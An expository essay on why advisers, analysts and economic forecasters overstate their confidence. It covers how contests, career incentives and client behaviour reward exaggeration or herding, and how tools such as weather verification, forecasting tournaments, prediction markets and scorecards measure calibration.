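A claim about past results differs from stated confidence, and exaggerating one is closer to overestimation and overplacement than to overprecision. But a client who cannot check the record has to decide how far to believe either. The order of the three consultants by claimed performance did not match their order by actual performance. If all three had exaggerated by the same amount, clients could have discounted every claim equally and still found the best consultant.

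This is direct evidence that professional advisers overstate their ability when clients cannot check, although it comes from only three firms. It doesn't show that exaggeration wins business, which would require knowing whether consultants who claimed more also gained more clients.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

A manager like Oz may be a con artist, or he may sincerely believe that the market exaggerates the risk of a disaster. Foster and Young point out that investors get the same result either way. But the difference matters to anyone trying to protect investors, because a con artist will stop if the scheme no longer pays, while a sincere manager will continue as long as he expects to be right.

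Sincere managers also pass the tests that clients use to catch liars. They are willing to put their own savings into the fund, and they may be more persuasive in person, as the candidates in Munich were when they privately felt more confident. A ban on commissions will not stop an adviser from recommending a poor investment that he believes is good.

Success makes a sincere manager harder to correct. Suppose he thinks the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 10%, the market's estimate, or 2%. After five years without a disaster, by Bayes' rule, he should raise his confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 60%. Five good years probably feel like much stronger evidence to him and his clients. The managers who made the same mistake and were unlucky have gone out of business, so those still looking for clients all have excellent records.

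Competition can drive out deceitful advisers by making honesty more profitable. Advisers who sincerely believe their own bad advice stay in business until their clients leave or their funds fail. That can take years, since most funds with a 10% chance of disaster each year survive for at least six years.

### Paying for reassurance

Clients may know that their advisers don't beat the market, and may be paying them for something else. Jenkinson and colleagues describe a theory by Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which advisers are "money doctors". In this theory, nervous investors need somebody they trust before they will take risks, even if that person has no special talent for picking investments.

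This can be a good deal for the client. Suppose a saver would keep all her money in cash without an adviser, and that shares return an average of 4 percentage points a year more than cash. If an adviser charges 1% a year and persuades her to buy shares, she comes out 3 points a year ahead on average, even if the adviser picks the shares at random. If the adviser sounded doubtful, she might keep her money in cash.

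Some of the adviser's confidence is then part of the service, but an adviser who understates how much a client could lose will still lead the client to take more risk than she wants. The theory explains why clients might pay for an adviser who doesn't beat the market, but it doesn't show that they would be worse off with one who described the risks accurately.

Sponsors may also want somebody to blame if a fund manager does badly, and following a consultant's recommendation gives them that defence. Jenkinson and colleagues cite evidence that the sponsors most worried about bad publicity are the most likely to use consultants, and that sponsors follow consultants' recommendations over their own expectations of how managers will perform. A consultant who states a firm view may give these sponsors a better defence than one who admits that the candidates look much alike.

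Another explanation is that the clients are overconfident too. Institutional Investor's *Asset Owners Hire the Managers They Know And End Up Underperforming* quotes Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz suggesting that sponsors may "truly believe" they can select good managers even if good performance does not usually last. A committee that believes it can select good managers has little reason to check how its past choices turned out.

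### When chasing returns makes sense

Poor results after hiring don't necessarily mean the client chose badly. A manager may have enough good ideas to invest $1 billion well but not $10 billion. If clients notice her skill and keep giving her money, her fund will grow until her edge is just large enough to cover her fees. New clients will then earn no more than they would elsewhere, while she gains from her skill through fees on a larger fund. The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green built a well-known model on this idea, in which investors who chase returns are behaving rationally.

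The evidence from consultants partly fits the idea that they find skilled managers whose funds then become too big. Jenkinson and colleagues found that recommended funds tended to be large, that large funds did worse, and that this seemed to explain the whole shortfall in the recommended funds' returns. But if the idea were right, the recommended funds should have beaten other funds of the same size, and Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations added value after allowing for size.

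The model fits public pension plans even less well. If clients stop adding money once a manager's advantage is gone, the managers they hire should do as well as other managers, but those that public plans hired did worse. So while some return-chasing may be a sensible response to skill, these plans appear to have been making mistakes.

### Giving up on picking managers

A client who cannot tell which managers are skilled can buy an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index. Jenkinson and colleagues note that choosing between index funds takes little judgment and that their managers need little monitoring. A client who buys one has much less need to decide whose confidence to trust.

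At the start of 2008, the investor Warren Buffett bet on this, backing a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, against five funds of hedge funds chosen by the firm Protégé Partners. Fortune (2016) reported that eight years into the ten-year bet, the index fund had gained 65.67%, or about 6.5% a year, while the hedge fund investments had gained an average of 21.87%, or about 2.5% a year. These results cover far fewer years than the 36-year calculation, and hedge funds often hold things other than shares, so the bet illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

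Clients can learn about managers as a group much faster than they can learn about any one of them. Suppose 400 managers each trail the benchmark by an average of 1 percentage point a year after fees, and their results vary independently with a standard deviation of 6 points. After one year, the standard error is 6 points for a single manager but only 0.3 points for the average of all 400, so the group's shortfall is more than three standard errors. Real managers own many of the same shares and tend to do well or badly together, so learning about the group takes longer in practice, but still far less than 36 years.

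The popularity of index funds is good evidence that some clients learn, but it doesn't show that they have become better at recognising accurate advisers. Those who switched may have learned only that the average manager isn't worth the fee, and the remaining managers can still compete for clients who believe they can spot an exception.

Many of those clients remain. American sponsors gave managers over $1.1 trillion in the decisions that Goyal and colleagues studied, which run to 2017. Consultants advised on an estimated $25 trillion worldwide in 2011 and $41 trillion by 2019, according to industry figures that Jenkinson and colleagues and Cookson and colleagues cite. Rising markets account for some of that growth, and consultants also advise on index funds, but clients were still paying for consultants' opinions.

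## Employers, analysts and professional forecasters

Employers should be harder to fool than clients. A client hears the finished advice, while a manager sees the drafts, sits in the meetings and can look up last year's forecasts. Employers also decide which advisers clients get to hear, so if they favour overconfident people, clients will have few others to choose from.

### Status among colleagues

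Overconfidence seems to help people gain status in groups. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012) reports six studies of people who wrongly believe they are better than others. In three of the studies, this belief led to higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups.

Colleagues may reward overconfidence without recognising it. According to Big Think, Michael Dufner and colleagues found very little overlap between the people who were overconfident and the people whom others saw that way. An employee known for arrogance may judge his abilities quite accurately, while a calm and popular colleague may overrate hers.

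These studies concern overplacement, and an organisation that promotes people who overrate themselves doesn't necessarily end up with people who are too sure of their forecasts. Employers can also select for a trait only if people keep it from one task to the next. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, overprecision was much more consistent than overplacement, with a reliability of 0.95 compared with 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But all of those quizzes were about trivia, and someone who is too sure about trivia may not be too sure about next year's sales.

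### What brokerages reward in analysts

The best evidence on careers comes from stock analysts, who work for brokerages and forecast companies' earnings. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They could not see the analysts' pay, so they counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious brokerages as a promotion and a move from one of these to a lesser brokerage as a demotion.

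Hong and Kubik measured accuracy by ranking each analyst against everyone else who had forecast the same company's earnings that year, so that covering an unpredictable company did not lower an analyst's score. They measured optimism by counting how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the others. They averaged both measures over three years. The table shows how analysts with extreme scores differed from the rest.

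| Analysts | Yearly chance of promotion (average 2.7%) | Yearly chance of demotion (average 7.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 1.4 points lower | 4.8 points higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 1.1 points higher | 2.5 points lower (not significant) |
| Most optimistic tenth | 2.5 points higher | 3.2 points lower |
| Least optimistic tenth | 0.3 points lower (not significant) | 0.4 points higher (not significant) |

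Brokerages therefore did reward accuracy, which some regulators and economists had doubted. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic had nearly twice the usual chance of promotion. Hong and Kubik also studied which analysts covered the most important companies within each brokerage. Analysts with poor accuracy were over 20% more likely than others to lose a company that at least 20 analysts followed. Optimism appeared to help analysts keep such companies, though that estimate was imprecise.

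The brokerages probably rewarded optimism because it brought in business, not because they mistook it for skill. Optimistic forecasts help stockbrokers find buyers and earn commissions, and they help investment bankers sell a company's new shares at a high price. If this is why brokerages reward optimism, they should care less about accuracy when an analyst covers companies whose shares the brokerage has brought to market. Hong and Kubik found some evidence of this. For an analyst who covered no such companies, being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of demotion by about six percentage points. If the brokerage had brought 5% of the companies she covered to market, the increase was about two points smaller.

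Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of demotion by 8.1 percentage points up to 1995, but by only about 4.6 from 1996. The evidence that optimism mattered more in those years is weaker. Hong and Kubik retell a well-known press story that Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who could not accept technology companies' own projections, and hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to. After the companies Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch gave him Microsoft to cover.

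These results show employers rewarding something other than accuracy, but they do not fit the market argument well. That argument assumes buyers cannot judge accuracy, whereas brokerages evidently could, at least roughly, and still preferred optimists. Publishing analysts' records would not change what a brokerage earns from an optimistic forecast.

Optimism is also different from overconfidence. An analyst who forecasts earnings of $2.10 a share when everyone else forecasts $2.00 hasn't said how sure she is. She could be sincerely optimistic but quite uncertain. Hong and Kubik's data contain no intervals or probabilities, so they cannot show whether brokerages reward overprecision.

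### Pleasing companies and future employers

Ke and Yu (2006) suggest that analysts also bias their forecasts to please a company's managers, who then give them better access to private information. If so, a biased forecast could help an analyst become more accurate later. The study links biased forecasts to analysts' accuracy and their chance of being fired, and finds the same effects whether or not the brokerage has an investment bank.

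Analysts who cover banks sometimes forecast the earnings of a possible employer. According to *Career concerns of banking analysts*, their first forecast of the year for such a bank is relatively optimistic and their last is relatively pessimistic, which presumably flatters the bank early on and then gives it an easy target to beat. They do not do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them. Analysts who bias their forecasts more are more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation. The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement that removed one reason for bias by making large American brokerages separate their research from investment banking, but evidently left others in place.

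Clients can correct for an analyst's bias if it is consistent. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low, while another's miss by three cents in either direction. The second analyst is more accurate, but a client who knows the first analyst's bias can add five cents and get the exact answer. *Analyst forecast consistency* finds that analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted and more likely to be named "All Stars", and that these benefits are greater where more of the investors are institutions.

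A client who knows the record of the bold forecaster in the earlier example could correct his overconfidence in the same way, by reading his "90%" as "60%". Overconfidence does more harm when it varies, or when the client has no record to correct it with.

### Promotion as a contest

Even employers who don't value confidence can promote overconfident people if they choose whoever gets the best results, as clients who chase returns do. Suppose ten equally able managers compete for one senior post. Nine are cautious, but the tenth underestimates how widely his results could vary, so he takes gambles the others avoid, and the standard deviation of his results is twice theirs. If all ten have the same average results and those results are normally distributed, he will win the post about 24% of the time, rather than the 10% his ability warrants.

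The gambler's advantage depends on the number of rivals. Against one average performer, he would win only half the time, because his gamble fails half the time. Against nine rivals, an average performance almost never wins, so he gives up little by risking a bad one. If a large company fills its top posts through successive rounds of such contests, overconfident people could therefore be much more common at the top than at the bottom.

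A forecaster who gambles is as likely to come last as first. As with fund managers who bet heavily, gambling makes sense only if success would help him more than failure would hurt him. Among the analysts Hong and Kubik studied, very poor accuracy affected careers slightly more than very good accuracy did, which should discourage gambling with forecasts.

### How a contest spoils honest probabilities

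Forecasters who compete for a single prize face a similar temptation, even if the organiser judges them by the Brier score. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the lower score wins. If both say "60%", they tie and split the prize. If one says "70%" instead, he scores 0.09 to his rival's 0.16 if the event happens, and 0.49 to 0.36 if it doesn't. He now wins 60% of the time, although his expected score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.25.

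His rival can reply with "80%", and he can answer with "90%". Claiming certainty is never worse than claiming less, whatever the other forecaster does, so both should end up saying "100%". They are then tied again, and each has the same share of the prize as when they were honest. But their expected Brier score is now 0.40, and anyone who relies on their forecasts believes the event is certain.

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest forecasters can expect the best score. The contest pays them for beating somebody else's score, and exaggeration can make that more likely even though it worsens their expected score. The model by Lichtendahl and Winkler mentioned near the beginning relies on this logic. Paying each forecaster for his own score restores the incentive to be honest. If each received $100 multiplied by one minus his score, honesty would earn $76 on average and saying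 "70%" would earn $75.

With more contestants, the prize also gives forecasters a reason to disagree with one another. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, and those with the best score split the prize. If all ten say the event is certain, each has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, for an expected share of 6%. Anyone who instead says it won't happen has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize. A stable outcome is for six to say "100%" and four to say "0%", which gives everyone an expected share of a tenth.

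Four of the ten forecasters are then stating the opposite of what they believe. The ten forecasts still average 60%, as they would if everyone had been honest, so a reader who averages them all loses nothing from the contest. But anyone who follows a single forecaster gets a false claim of certainty.

### The economist who predicted the recession

After a surprise, audiences often look for whoever predicted it. Suppose a recession starts in one year out of ten and nobody can tell which. Of a hundred economists, ninety put the chance at 10% every year and ten always put it at 90%. When a recession starts, only those ten will have predicted it, because they predict one every year.

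Their expected Brier score is 0.73, compared with 0.09 for the economists who always say "10%". A newspaper looking for someone who foresaw the recession will therefore choose from the ten worst forecasters in the country. These economists may be sincere, and the newspaper may report their success accurately.

Hong and Kubik found that having one extremely accurate forecast slightly raised an analyst's chance of promotion, beyond what average accuracy would explain, and made little difference to the chance of demotion. They suggest that a great success on one stock may get an analyst noticed. The effect may be small because brokerages see all of an analyst's forecasts, not only the famous ones.

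### Safety in numbers

A forecaster who worries about looking incompetent has a reason to keep predictions close to everyone else's. Economists usually trace this idea to a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers protect their reputations by copying one another. This works because able people tend to notice the same evidence, so agreement is a sign of ability.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure can be. An employer has two analysts and thinks each has a 50% chance of being able. Able analysts all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The others guess at random. By Bayes' rule, the employer should then believe that an analyst is able with the following probabilities:

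| | Her colleague said the same | Her colleague said the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| She was right | 65% | 53% |
| She was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong hurts the analyst badly if her colleague is right, but barely if he is wrong too. She also gains less from being right alone than from being right along with him. If she hears his forecast before making her own, and the employer assumes both forecasts are honest, it is in her interest to contradict him only if she is at least 88% sure he is wrong.

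Inexperienced analysts have good reason to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At the same level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Experienced analysts make bolder forecasts, and in a 1998 working paper Hong and colleagues found that they also tend to publish earlier.

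This may be consistent with the finding that optimistic analysts get promoted, even though optimists also depart from the consensus. A bold forecast can be unusually high or unusually low, and an unusually low one doesn't help a brokerage sell shares. The two studies also measure different things. Analysts needed at least three years' experience before Hong and Kubik could score them, so their results leave out many of the beginners for whom boldness is most dangerous.

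In the earlier example of a client who divides her trust between two advisers, the less trusted adviser gained most by exaggerating because he had little to lose. A young analyst has her whole career at stake, and an employer who compares her with her colleagues will hold it against her if she is wrong when they are right.

Forecasters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate when most of the reward goes to the winner and coming last is no worse than coming second. If one conspicuous mistake can end a career but a shared one is forgivable, they have an incentive to herd. The same forecaster may do both at different ages. According to Hong and Kubik, studies of mutual fund managers and economic forecasters have found patterns like the one among stock analysts.

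Whether a forecast is bold or conventional does not show how overconfident the forecaster is. An analyst who predicts earnings of $2.30 when the consensus is $2.00, and gives a 90% range of $1.80 to $2.80, is bold but may be well calibrated. A colleague who repeats the consensus and gives a 90% range of $1.99 to $2.01 takes no risk with his reputation but is probably very overconfident.

Herding can also make a client overconfident when no individual analyst is. If nine analysts copy another's forecast of $2.00, the client has only one analyst's opinion but may treat the agreement as strong evidence, as it would be if all ten had reached that figure independently.

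### An anonymous survey of economists

Every quarter, around 40 economists forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other measures for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They also give probabilities, so readers can check how sure the forecasters are as well as how accurate. The bank does not publish their names with their answers.

The forecasters were very overconfident. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) summarises an analysis by Campbell and Moore, who found that the forecasters reported 53% confidence in their forecasts but were right 23% of the time. This gap of 30 percentage points is as large as the bold forecaster's in the earlier example. Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism among the forecasters, which fits the idea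 that stock analysts are optimistic because optimism helps to sell shares.

Because the survey was anonymous, the economists are unlikely to have exaggerated their confidence for strategic reasons. Giving narrow ranges can't win someone a client or a promotion if nobody knows who gave them. If economists overstated their confidence only to impress people, they should have become better calibrated when they answered anonymously.

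However, forecasters may not prepare a separate answer for the anonymous survey. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, point out that many of them also take part in surveys that publish their names, and present evidence that they give both the same forecasts for convenience. Their public incentives could therefore affect their anonymous answers too.

To see whether this happens, Gemmi and Valchev compared how forecasters used public information, such as the latest growth figures or the results of the previous survey, with how they used private information from their own models and judgment. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too little weight to public information and too much to private information, while one who wants to blend in would do the opposite.

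They found the pattern expected of people who want to stand out. They found no sign of it in the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff make for internal use, which the public sees only after five years. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because the Federal Reserve's forecast comes from a single institution, and its staff may differ from commercial forecasters in more than their incentives.

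As in the contest with ten forecasters, the exaggerations tend to cancel out. Honest forecasters would all rely on the same public figures, so an error in those figures would affect every forecast and remain in the average. Errors in private judgments differ between forecasters, so averaging removes most of them. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the desire to stand out makes the average forecast 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs. They also estimate that the true spread of opinion is 20% to 80% smaller than the published one, because the same desire makes forecasters appear to disagree more than they do.

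Other economists explain much the same behaviour without any strategy. A forecaster who overrates his private model will rely on it too heavily, whether or not he wants to be noticed. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) state their view in their title, *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas find that forecasters revise their predictions too much, which they say both strategic and behavioural theories could explain. But they also find that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information, which existing theories do not explain. They propose that forecasters trust their own information too much.

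Even if Gemmi and Valchev are right, their explanation covers only part of what Campbell and Moore found. Gemmi and Valchev's evidence concerns forecasters' best guesses, such as growth of 2%, and forecasters can move their best guesses away from the crowd without claiming to be more confident in them. A desire to stand out more easily explains why forecasts are too far apart than why each forecaster's range is too narrow.

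Market selection could still contribute to this overconfidence, because anonymity doesn't change who the forecasters are. If employers hired the economists who sounded surest, and those economists sincerely believed what they said, they would be overconfident in an anonymous survey too. But economists picked at random might be just as overconfident, because people in general give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute this to people not spreading probability widely enough to allow for what they don't know. People are aware that their knowledge is limited, but they don't know how to express that in numbers.

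The economists' 30-point gap is also no larger than the gaps researchers find in people who have never sold a forecast, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar economists who answered the same questions but whose jobs never depended on sounding sure.

The survey's forecasters are also more overconfident in some forecasts than in others. An analysis on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, compared the forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their errors. On average, the two matched for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports that the economist Marco Del Negro did the analysis using data from 1982 to 2022, and that it found the forecasters overconfident about outcomes a year or two ahead.

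This is hard to reconcile with a hit rate of 23% unless long-range forecasts were much worse than that or the two methods measure somewhat different things, since the average size of errors and the frequency of correct answers need not lead to the same conclusion. But the difference between short and long horizons comes from a single method applied to a single survey. If employers had only selected people who are too sure of everything, those people should be too sure about next quarter as well. Perhaps they aren't because they learn within months how a next-quarter forecast turned out, and have done so many times.

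## When markets reward accuracy instead

Frequent feedback may help advisers become better calibrated, but a market rewards the improvement only if buyers can see it and care about it. That is most likely when:

- advisers make claims that events can prove wrong by a known date, and state how sure they are
- outcomes arrive quickly and often, so that luck averages out
- buyers can trace a mistake to one adviser, and not to a committee or to their own use of the advice
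- buyers see the record at no cost (when checking cost a lottery ticket, most participants in the weight-guessing study never checked)
- buyers lose something when the advice is wrong.

A pundit's audience has almost none of these advantages. Fund managers' clients can check past records and have money at stake, but luck can hide a manager's skill for decades. Rain forecasts come close to meeting every condition.

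### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service began adding a percentage chance of rain to its public forecasts in 1965. Some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first, but the percentages soon became accepted. Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

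Researchers can check these forecasts on a scale impossible for political ones. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million rain forecasts that three providers issued over two years. The Weather Service's forecasts for one to three days ahead were well calibrated, though its three-day forecasts put the chance of rain about six percentage points too low on average.

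Companies that compete for viewers do worse. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), a blog summary of a book by Nate Silver, compares what happened after forecasts of a 100% chance of rain. It rained 98% of the time when the forecast came from the Weather Service, 92% when it came from the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, and 68% when it came from a local television station. (The local figure seems to come from a study in Kansas City, so other cities may differ.)

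Silver blames viewers' reactions. In a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, he explains that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. A forecaster at the Weather Channel told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) found that the channel's forecasts were biased towards rain, especially from April to September, although its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. According to a conference paper of the same title by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, the channel also avoided forecasts of exactly 50%, perhaps because viewers would think the forecaster had no idea.

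Exaggerating the chance of rain doesn't help even the viewers who most hate getting wet. Someone who would rather carry an umbrella needlessly four times than get soaked once should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, so she needs to know when it really is above 20%.

Weather forecasting therefore supports only part of the case for feedback. It shows that people can become well calibrated when they learn the outcome every day. But the best-calibrated forecasts came from a public agency that does not depend on ratings. Local stations kept their audiences without broadcasting those forecasts, which were free to use, even though viewers could see whether it had rained. Viewers noticed one kind of mistake much more than the other, and stations adjusted their forecasts accordingly.

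Viewers may also want forecasts for more days than meteorologists can predict well. When the Boston station WFXT cut its forecast from five days to four, its chief meteorologist felt more confident in the shorter one. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* reports that viewers called to ask where the fifth day had gone, and the station soon restored it.

### How many predictions a buyer needs

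Suppose an adviser says "90%" every time and is right 75% of the time. After *n* independent predictions, the standard error of his hit rate is √(0.75 × 0.25/*n*), or 0.433/√*n*. The 0.15 gap between his confidence and his accuracy equals two standard errors when *n* is about 33.

Exposing the overconfidence of an adviser with stated confidence *q* and accuracy *a* takes 4*a*(1 − *a*)/(*q* − *a*)² predictions. That is 11 predictions for the bold forecaster in the earlier example, who says "90%" and is right 60% of the time, and 204 for an adviser who says "90%" and is right 85% of the time.

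These figures are minimums because luck still has about an even chance of hiding the gap at that point, as with the fund manager's edge. A buyer needs about 133 to be 98% sure of catching the adviser.

The table shows how long three kinds of adviser would take to produce 33 checkable forecasts. The pundit's figure assumes one television appearance a week and the prediction rate Metaxas and Leigh found in Australia, 20 predictions in 107 appearances.

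| Adviser | Checkable forecasts a year | Time to reach 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Television pundit | about 10 | over 3 years |
| Economist forecasting growth, inflation and unemployment for each year | 3 | 11 years |
| Rain forecaster for one city | 365 | about 5 weeks |

All three would take longer in practice, because only forecasts made with about 90% confidence count towards this test. If the rain forecaster says "90%" on one day in ten, she needs about 11 months. Pundits rarely state a probability, so few of their forecasts would count.

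The predictions must also be independent, which is a serious problem for economists because one oil shock can spoil forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment together. If the successes of any two predictions have a correlation of 0.1, then 33 predictions carry only as much information as eight independent ones, and even a million carry no more than ten would. A client who wants to know whether an economist is overconfident may therefore have to wait for several recessions, however many forecasts the economist publishes.

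### Forecasts that take decades to check

Many long-range forecasts can never be checked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found historical forecasts hard to score because they were often imprecise. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for instance, a government stops collecting the statistics it refers to.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders.

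The 25-year nuclear forecasts were surprisingly good. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfection earns 1. The scores measure discrimination, meaning how well forecasters ranked countries by risk, rather than calibration. Some of the ranking was also easy. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, forecasters didn't need exceptional insight to worry more about Pakistan than about Ireland.

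So few countries acquired nuclear weapons that one event could have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war before then would have erased their lead. An employer who wanted to promote the best forecasters of 1997 would not have known who they were until they were about to retire.

Shorter deadlines help, but not always enough. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, barely more than the 33 needed to expose one large and consistent error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and people with proven forecasting records did about equally well overall.

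### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence organisations, began a series of large forecasting tournaments. Competing teams assigned probabilities to the possible answers to political and economic questions with fixed deadlines. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, identified a small group of unusually accurate people, whom it called superforecasters.

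The tournaments provide good evidence that accuracy can improve. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Part of this comes from picking talented people. Part seems to come from how they work, since the project's randomised trials found that teams beat individuals, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.)

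There is much less evidence that intelligence agencies then changed whom they listened to. When Knowledge at Wharton asked Tetlock some years later what impact the tournaments had had, he answered, "That's to be determined." The British government did set up an internal tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, in which civil servants, diplomats and intelligence professionals answer questions about geopolitics. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that they forecast anonymously. Anonymity protects junior officials who disagree with their superiors, but presumably makes it harder for anyone to earn a promotion with a good record.

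Some clients pay for accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. This market is small compared with television punditry or fund management. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that knowing what to do with a probability may be the harder problem for most decision makers.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market penalises overconfidence even if no buyer of advice keeps a record of past forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents implies a probability of about 75%. Suppose a trader is 90% sure of events that happen 60% of the time. If he buys contracts on them at 75 cents, he will lose an average of 15 cents per contract. As he loses money, he has less influence on the price, a process known as market selection.

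The resulting prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows forecasters the market price on some of its questions before they answer. In *The copier line*, an analysis posted on a forum, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were shown. None of the rest had reliably beaten it, once Dominus allowed for the number who had tried.

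Good Judgment disputes this for one subject. It claims that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. One outcome can't show whose probability was better, as with the forecasts of Clinton's chances in 2016. The superforecasters' whole record on rate decisions would be stronger evidence.

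Prediction markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But many of their customers are there to gamble, so growth in trading doesn't show that newspaper readers have abandoned overconfident columnists for market prices. Markets also work badly for distant events, because few traders want to wait decades to be paid.

### Scorecards and public bets

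A published scorecard could help audiences judge accuracy, as prices help traders. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a project run by political scientists, lists forecasts by experts, an online forecasting community and three AI companies side by side and notes which questions have been settled. Readers can then compare accuracy on the same questions. The comparison cannot show whether publishing scores makes forecasters more accurate, because it has no similar group whose scores stayed private.

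It is also unclear whether readers will use such records, given Hanson's second-hand story of the media firm that gave up on them. Software may be more likely to use them. According to Hindustan Times, the start-up Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records to help its AI forecaster select which pundits to use. A program can read every column a pundit has written at little cost, and its selection need not depend on how entertaining the pundit is.

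Public bets test stated confidence before the outcome is known. An adviser who is really 90% sure would expect to break even by risking $90 to win $10, so he should accept slightly better odds. If he privately believes the chance is 60%, he can expect to lose $30 on the original bet, so he has good reason to refuse. A refusal isn't proof of exaggeration, because he may dislike gambling or suspect that the other side knows more. But it gives a client some information on the day of the claim, while a track record may take years to build.

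The result of a bet is much less informative than the willingness to make it. Buffett's bet against hedge funds took ten years to produce one outcome. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on many smaller bets, agreeing beforehand how far each result should change their minds. Scorecards would show who keeps to the agreement. The proposal addresses the excuses Tetlock heard from experts, but there is no data yet on whether it improves accuracy or leads audiences to abandon the losers.

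### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A good record can also mislead, because the simplest way to get one is to choose easy questions. An honest forecaster who answers only questions on which she can be 95% sure will have an expected Brier score of about 0.05. If she takes on questions on which no one can reliably do better than 60%, her expected score worsens to 0.24, though she is no less skilled or honest. Scores are therefore comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions.

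Calibration has a deeper weakness, which is that a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can ruin his calibration by making it rain whenever the rule puts the chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster can choose his numbers partly at random, he can become well calibrated in the long run whatever the opponent does.

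In one method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and tallies how often it rained after each. Suppose he has said "40%" and "50%" equally often, and that it rained on 48% of the "40%" days and 42% of the "50%" days. So "40%" has been too low and "50%" too high. Today he tosses a coin to decide which to say. If it rains, his record gets worse if he said "40%" and better if he said "50%". A dry day does the reverse. The opponent has to choose the weather without seeing the coin, so on average the harm and the improvement nearly cancel.

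The forecaster can always find either a number that has been exactly right or two neighbouring numbers, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high, because "0%" can never be too high and "100%" can never be too low. He chooses between the two neighbours by tossing a coin, which is weighted if their errors are unequal. Over time, each frequently used number comes to match how often it rained on the days he used it, to within about the gap between neighbouring numbers. Smaller gaps bring the match closer.

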